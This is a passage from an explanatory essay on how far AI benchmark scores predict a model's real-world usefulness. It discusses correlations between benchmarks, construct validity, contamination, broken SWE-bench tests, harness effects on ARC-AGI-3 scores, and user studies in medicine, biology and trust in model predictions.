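The 95% range is 1.96 times this in either direction, or about ±18 points. If the prediction is 80%, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from 62% to 98%. With the costs used earlier, $5 for a check and $100 for an unnoticed error, an unchecked answer costs $38 on average if the true rate is 62% and $2 if it is 98%. The lawyer should check every answer in the first case and none in the second, but she can't tell from the general score which case she is in.

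The same correlation can be good enough for choosing between models. The table assumes normally distributed errors that are independent between models.

| Gap between two models' general scores | Expected gap on the task | Chance that the higher scorer is better at the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 3 points | 59% |
| 1 standard deviation | 12 points | 83% |
| 2 standard deviations | 24 points | 97% |

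A general score is a good way to rule out a weak model. But most buyers choose between leading models with similar scores, and for them the score may be little better than chance at predicting which model will do better on a new task.

The ECI formula gives another reason why the order of models' scores is easier to predict than their level. If the formula is right, the more capable model has the higher expected score on every task, but the level depends on the task's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 88% on a task with a difficulty of 140 and 12% on a task with a difficulty of 180. Someone who has never tested any model on a task has little basis for choosing between these figures. Even ±18 points is therefore optimistic, because it holds only if the lawyer knows the average and spread of models' scores on her task, and their correlation with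 the general score.

Published correlations may also overstate how well a general score predicts success for a buyer choosing among similar models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. One of its series runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. If the general scores of the models on a buyer's shortlist vary half as much as those in the study, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55.

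### Tests on commonsense and economic benchmarks

Two studies from August 2026 examined predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on something else. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) asked whether common-sense benchmarks predict success on other tasks that require common sense. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the second of which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. They then ran the same models on eight other tasks, such as reasoning about someone's false belief, working out what a speaker implies and judging whether a story is physically plausible.

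The benchmarks predicted performance well on only some of these tasks. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, and the benchmarks also predicted performance well on TRIP, the test of physical plausibility. For the test of implied meaning, several correlations were negative. On average, at most about one model ranked in the top three on both a benchmark and a task, and a model's rank differed by six places between the two. With 23 models, unrelated rankings would differ by about 7.7 places on average.

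Correlations like the one for false beliefs may exist only because some models are better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore controlled for model size, model family, and scores on three benchmarks, one each for grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science. No correlation remained statistically significant, but with so few models and so many controls, the test could have missed a real effect.

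They also predicted each model family's scores from the results of the other five. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction explains, which is negative if the prediction is worse than guessing the average. For false beliefs, predictions from size and the control benchmarks alone had an R² of −0.28, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, adding them raised it from 0.04 to 0.45. For sarcasm and for CEI, a test of social and emotional reasoning, every prediction had a negative R².

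Some of the failures may be due to noise. CEI had only 31 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%, and no predictor can do well against scores this noisy. The models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, are also small and old by the standards of 2026. Even so, the study gives little support to the common practice of picking the benchmark whose name sounds most like one's task. Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks in their own domain, such as social reasoning, than with tasks in other domains. Benchmarks revised to fix known flaws predicted no better than the originals.

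Zhu's results for economic benchmarks are more encouraging. Zhu analyzed 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, using data from a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis as of July 6, 2026. Four of the leaderboard's 12 benchmarks are meant to represent paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds for success before looking at the data.

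Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores on the hidden benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is about 7 points and the 95% range is about ±14 points. Replacing the average with three factors reduced the typical error to 0.43 standard deviations. This small gain was statistically significant under the best-fitting method, but another family of methods reversed it.

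Much of the variation that the benchmarks share reflects progress over time. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true fall could be zero. But if newer models do better at everything, the part of the general score that reflects release date doesn't help a buyer compare models from the same month.

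The 77% also overstates how well a user could predict success on a new task. The 11 predictors included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not try the harder test of hiding all four at once. The predictions also relied on other models' results on the hidden benchmark, as those of Ruan and colleagues did. Zhu notes that the analysis covers only one leaderboard, so it does not show how well the scores predict real professional work.

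The two studies' results may differ for several reasons, including the tiny tests in the first. Another possible reason is that developers compete on the economic benchmarks, which appear on a prominent leaderboard, while few compete on tests of implied meaning. Neither study tested this explanation, but it would fit the contingent world, in which abilities improve together only if developers work on all of them.

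### What does a benchmark measure?

A user with no data on her own task has to go by what a benchmark is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review led by researchers at the University of Oxford, examined 445 benchmarks for evidence of construct validity. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them to 522 with a keyword search and a language model. Then 29 experts decided which to include and recorded the ability each benchmark was supposed to measure, its task, its metric and the claims its creators made. For GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

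About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% included items chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of this, but its users then have to assume that it is.

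The choice of items in a benchmark affects what its scores can predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate the effects of ability and model size on benchmark scores. The average correlation between scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what model size would predict, so size accounts for some of the correlation but far from all of it. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's own model, which accounts for size and assumes an S-shaped relation between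 ability and score, gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. Accounting for size may not explain the difference, because a version with only the S-shaped relation gave almost the same split. Kearns's model also had a lower average error than principal components when predicting the strongest language models' scores on a hidden task (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

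Zhu proposes that the creators of a new benchmark report two tests. The first is whether the benchmark forms its own factor after they remove the effect of release date. The second is whether several factors from existing benchmarks predict its scores better than a single average does. The economic benchmarks failed the first test but passed the second, so they share some structure that a single average misses, but there is no good evidence that they measure a separate "economic" ability.

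Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should first set out a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities, and then check whether the scores fit. For instance, a model that is good at reasoning should do well at both logical syllogisms and number sequences, and its reasoning score should be related to its working memory score. Psychologists can rarely test the same people on many abilities, but researchers can easily give one language model hundreds of tests. However, the best-developed theories describe people, and abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in language models.

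Some critics reject general benchmarks altogether. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) recounts an objection that Raji and colleagues raised in 2021. Public contests on fixed tests had brought progress on narrow problems such as speech recognition and translation, but researchers then used the same format to support claims about general ability. Saxon and colleagues add that combining many benchmarks does not solve the problem, since each covers only a tiny part of what people might ask a model to do. Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian court made the airline honour the discount. They think general benchmarks were unlikely to predict this failure, but a test built from the airline's own rules could have exposed it.

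The best reply to the critics is that the shared factors are real, since correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 would be very surprising if each benchmark measured only skill at its own tasks. But a shared factor describes differences between models, and the critics are mostly concerned with what a model can be relied on to do. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent on a benchmark and 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25 percent on the lawyer's deadlines. The correlation is perfect, but the best model still gets more than half of the deadlines wrong.

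Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to keep the idea of generality without assuming an underlying intelligence. They define a model's generality as

*E*(*M*) = the average of *f*(*M*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*,

where *f*(*M*, *t*) is the performance of model *M* on task *t*, and *Q* gives the probability of each task. The definition makes the user's problem explicit. The average score on a suite estimates generality for one particular *Q*, the suite's own mix of tasks, and the lawyer's *Q* consists mostly of tasks that the suite leaves out. Dhar and colleagues also argue that so-called intelligence tests, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, do not track people's preferences between models or success on practical tasks. They support this only with plots of a limited set of models, so it is weak evidence about the size of the mismatch.

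### Which cases will the model get right?

In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. Someone who knows only this figure has to give every AIME problem the same 79.8% chance of success, whether easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to argue for rating each test item by its demands.

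The researchers wrote 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge. Two others measure how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A story in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it, might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales. The researchers also recorded how hard each answer was to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

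A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half of the time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. The ratings also show that a civil-service exam meant to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on several other abilities, and that three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

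Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using the item ratings and a record of which items the model had answered correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item the model answered correctly gets a higher predicted probability of success than one it answered wrongly. A perfect predictor scores 1. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because every item gets the same probability. The predictors based on ratings averaged 0.84 on items similar to those they were trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

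The table shows what these figures might be worth to a firm with 1,000 answers, 90% of them correct. The costs are the same as before, so the firm should check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The table assumes that the predicted probabilities match the firm's actual success rates and that the underlying scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread.

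| What the firm knows | AUROC | Answers to check | Errors missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy only | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Item ratings, new benchmark | 0.75 | 650 | 10 | $4,280 |
| Item ratings, new task | 0.81 | 530 | 11 | $3,770 |
| Item ratings, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 480 | 11 | $3,470 |

The lawyer's questions are most like a new benchmark, for which the saving is about 14%. Even this may be too high, because the predicted probabilities were also less accurate on new benchmarks, where the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point on familiar tasks. When the threshold for checking is a 5% chance of error, a 4-point gap can put many answers on the wrong side of it.

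The decline on new benchmarks was also steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to gaps in the range of demands their items covered and partly to a shortage of very hard items. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, answered 84% of the items correctly, which left relatively few failures to learn from. Models have improved a great deal since then, so predicting the failures of current ones would require harder items. *Scales++* (2025) reuses the demand ratings to select small subsets of test items that make evaluation cheaper, not to predict success on a user's own cases.

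The method is practical because someone can rate a new question without knowing its answer. However, its knowledge scales cover broad fields, such as the social sciences, which is a weakness for the lawyer. Two deadline questions under different courts' rules could get nearly identical ratings, and therefore nearly identical predictions, even if the model's training covered one court's rules well and the other's not at all.

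## Why do scores fail to carry over to similar real work?

Suppose the lawyer finds a benchmark of questions about filing deadlines, and a model scores 90% on it. This score is a better guide for her than one on unrelated tasks, but the model's accuracy on her own questions may still not be 90%. The model may have seen the test questions during training, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The evaluators may have run the model through different software from hers, or accepted answers that she could not use. They also gave the model complete questions, while she has to decide what to tell it and what to do with the reply. Some of these factors make the score too high as a forecast and others make it too low, so she can't correct it by subtracting a fixed margin.

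### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or discussion of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on a large part of the public web, which includes most benchmarks. A model may have seen the file of questions and answers itself, or a blog post that works through some of them. Its score is then too high as a forecast for work that nobody has published, such as a new client's case. (It may be about right for someone who asks standard textbook questions, since the same memory helps with those.)

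Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination. They can search the web for the test questions, reword the questions to see whether accuracy falls, or hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tried all three methods on MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were no longer leading models by then.

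For the web search, Reddy M and Karmakar took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 513 questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. By this test, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions. The search shows what is online, not what the developers trained on. They also did not measure how much contamination raised accuracy. They estimated about four percentage points by multiplying the models' accuracy (0.74) by the contamination rate (0.138) and an assumed factor of 0.4.

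For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions twice, once using different words and once replacing names with descriptions. The models' average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on those with descriptions. The drop may mean that the models had partly memorised the original wording. However, having to work out what a description refers to makes a question harder for anyone, and GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on its own rewordings than on the originals, while four of the other five models did worse.

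The largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, but each subject had only about 17 questions. The results by subject are also inconsistent with the results by model. Average accuracy on the original questions is 66.0% across subjects but 61.5% across models, although both averages should be based on the same answers.

In the third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar returned to the 513 questions and hid either a wrong answer option or a long word in the question. The models restored the option exactly 14.2% of the time and the word 47.4% of the time. When options with at least half of the text right were also counted, an average of 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. This figure is almost certainly too high, because Reddy M and Karmakar compare it with random guessing, and someone who has never seen a question can often fill a gap from the context. A fairer comparison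 would repeat the test on newly written questions.

DeepSeek-R1's results were especially odd. It answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly, when guessing gives 25%. It never restored a word or option exactly, but it partly restored 76.6% of the options. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the ideas in MMLU without the wording. More likely, their program failed to extract the final answers from the model's long replies. The three experiments leave little doubt that many MMLU questions are easy to find online, but they do not show how many points contamination adds to a score.

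The evidence of memorisation is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task is a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code to fix the problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about the tasks, trying different approaches over 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did this from a task's ID alone and even gave the right line numbers, which it could not have guessed from context.

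OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models had memorised, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it got the name from a later version of the software. If the model solved all 31 from memory, those tasks alone added 6.2 percentage points to its score.

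Even when the exact questions are kept out of the training data, a model can still learn a benchmark's typical patterns from similar examples, as Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?*. He compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks. In an older result he cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a set of public physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. Contamination probably accounts for part of this difference, though the new questions may also have been harder.

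### Faulty test items

A mistake in an answer key can make a score too low by rejecting correct answers, or too high by accepting wrong ones. OpenAI found many cases of correct answers being rejected when it audited the 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws.

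In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task asks for a change to the program Pylint, and its tests check for a function called "get_annotation". A correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. For example, the tests for a task from the mathematics package SymPy cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

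OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without knowing the tests, and all the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have caused most of the remaining failures.

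OpenAI's choice of tasks to audit also made overly lenient tests harder to find. Wrong solutions can pass such tests, so the tasks that have them tend to be among those that models appear to solve, which OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the figure would be higher if the filter missed any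 broken tasks.

In SWE-bench Pro, some tests were too strict and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading, which would lower scores. Other tests were too lenient, which would raise them. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents considered them the main problem in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have accepted incomplete solutions, or the model may have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which happened, or whether the model's true success rate is higher or lower than 80.3%.

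### The harness

A harness is the software, prompts and tools through which evaluators run a model on a test. Changing the harness can greatly change the score, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day in September 2026.

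ARC Prize tested two harnesses, each at six settings for how much the model reasons. The Standard harness is the same for models from every company, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

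| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

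OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models deserve higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

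The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model works under the same conditions. It is also more relevant to a firm that plans to run models through its own simple software, without keeping their reasoning. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to people who use ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex, since OpenAI says both products keep reasoning and condense long conversations. If the lawyer uses a legal product that another company built on Astra, she would need to ask how that product handles the model's memory.

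Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports, including one of the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still scored far higher than its predecessor, but the comparison exaggerated the improvement by 37 points.

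The problem also affects SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software, computing environments and text limits it used to run the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, performance improved significantly, and its main chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

Even the format of the questions can affect a score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five recent models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Their average accuracy was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in another. The general instructions to the models also differed, so the format may not account for the whole difference. A score underestimates how well a model will perform for a user whose set-up is better than the evaluator's, and overestimates it if the user's set-up is worse.

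### Code that passes tests

A scoring rule can work as its designers intended and still not measure what the user needs. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests. But in an open-source project, a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the project, usually reviews a change before it is adopted. Maintainers also want the code to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not break anything else.

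METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means adopting it.) METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

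Maintainers can disagree about a change even if it is good. METR therefore also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 34.9 points lower before the adjustment. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

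The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for being badly written. Someone who needs a short program to use once may not mind badly written code, so the test score predicts how useful the code will be better for that person than for a maintainer.

OpenAI found that many tests are too strict, while METR found little sign of this. METR asked the maintainers to review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found an acceptable change for only one task. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that a model often failed, and it asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether they actually had. METR's sample is also small. With one such task in 27, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. SWE-bench Verified can therefore underestimate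 models on some tasks and overestimate them on many others.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. The gap also seemed to grow over time, as test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate. But that difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best when released.

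The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The test score overstates how often someone could use a model's first attempt unchanged. It may be more accurate for someone who returns the code with comments and asks for another version.

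### People using the model

Most benchmarks test a model without a user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between a model's performance alone and its performance with users. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical situations and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten situations, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

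Some participants used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

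The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between patients' own accounts and neatly written test cases the preformulation gap. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

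More information got lost after the model replied. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One correct condition was enough for a correct answer, so naming fewer conditions would have lowered the success rate even if participants had chosen them at random.

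The usual tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but how well they did in a given situation had no clear relation to how well real people did.

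The study used models from 2024, and the participants read about symptoms instead of having them. Newer models may ask better questions, and a sick person may describe the symptoms more fully or may be too worried to do so. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often people today get good medical advice from a model, but much better evidence that a model's score on complete, well-written cases can greatly overestimate how well its users will do.

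Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied work that also required physical skill. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. One group could use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

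The models may still have helped. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, the success rate with a model could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

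Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

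Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why strong benchmark scores did not lead to a larger benefit. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, but novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, for instance, the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have led to a larger benefit.

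Novices got much more help from models on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of success. The main exception was a set of longer virology tasks, on which novices scored 0.534 with a model and 0.582 without one. On several benchmarks, novices with models roughly matched or beat the models alone.

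The two biology studies may have had different results because their tasks differed. On a computer, a novice can copy the whole question into the model and copy its answer back, which is close to how evaluators test a model alone. In a laboratory, someone has to notice what is going wrong, describe it and then carry out the advice by hand. Neither study tested this explanation, but it also fits the medical results, since the models did far better with the full descriptions than with participants' own accounts. If this explanation is right, the lawyer can expect results closer to a model's test score when she gives the model the full court order and the relevant rules than when she describes the case from memory.

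## How do people turn scores and examples into reliance?

A score that correctly predicts a model's accuracy on the lawyer's questions helps her only if she relies on the model about as much as that accuracy warrants. In experiments, people usually follow a model more when it has a high score, but often by less than the score warrants, and a meaningless score can have a similar effect. People also judge a model by the answers they have seen, and a few answers can mislead them about how accurate the rest are.

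### Scores for the same task

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers in the US to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. For each date, the workers read about the two people and made a prediction, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

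Some participants got no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that its accuracy on a large set of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All participants saw the same predictions for 40 dates, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated figure. The figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with these accuracies that made the same predictions for those dates. After 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then predicted the other 20.

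Yin and colleagues measured how often participants' final predictions agreed with the model's, and how often participants switched to the model's prediction after initially disagreeing. The switching rate is the reliance level that Guo and colleagues later defined. The paper plots these rates without listing them. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) read the plots as showing that, before the feedback, participants agreed with the model on about 75% of dates if they had seen no stated accuracy or one of 60% or 70%, and on about 80% if they had seen one of 90% or 95%.

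The difference in reliance is a little larger than the difference in agreement, because people often agree with a model without relying on it. Participants who had seen no figure switched in about 30% of disagreements, which implies that they initially disagreed with the model on about 36% of dates. To raise their agreement from 75% to 80%, they would have needed to switch in about 44% of disagreements.

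Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it. In this experiment, the feedback reduced the effect of stated accuracy but left it statistically significant, although He and colleagues describe the feedback as cancelling it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

Nearly all participants relied on the model too little. Only 68 of the 1,994 (3.4%) did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so almost everyone would have scored higher by accepting all of its predictions. But at that point, participants did not know their own accuracy.

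After the feedback, all ten groups (five levels of stated accuracy, each with and without the bonus) agreed with the model more often, including people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. If they had only compared the two figures, they would have relied on it less. Yin and colleagues think people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own, and the results for 176 participants support this. Their own accuracy was higher than the model's stated 60% or 70% but lower than the 80% they saw it achieve, and on average they followed the model more after the feedback.

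Two further experiments varied how often the model was right. In one, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the dates, and its stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still affected people who had seen the model get everything right, but had no detectable effect on those who had seen it get 55% right.

In the other experiment, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, then all saw the same predictions for the other 20. They followed the model more in the second half if it had done better in the first, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. This time the stated accuracy also affected people who had seen the model get 55% right, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

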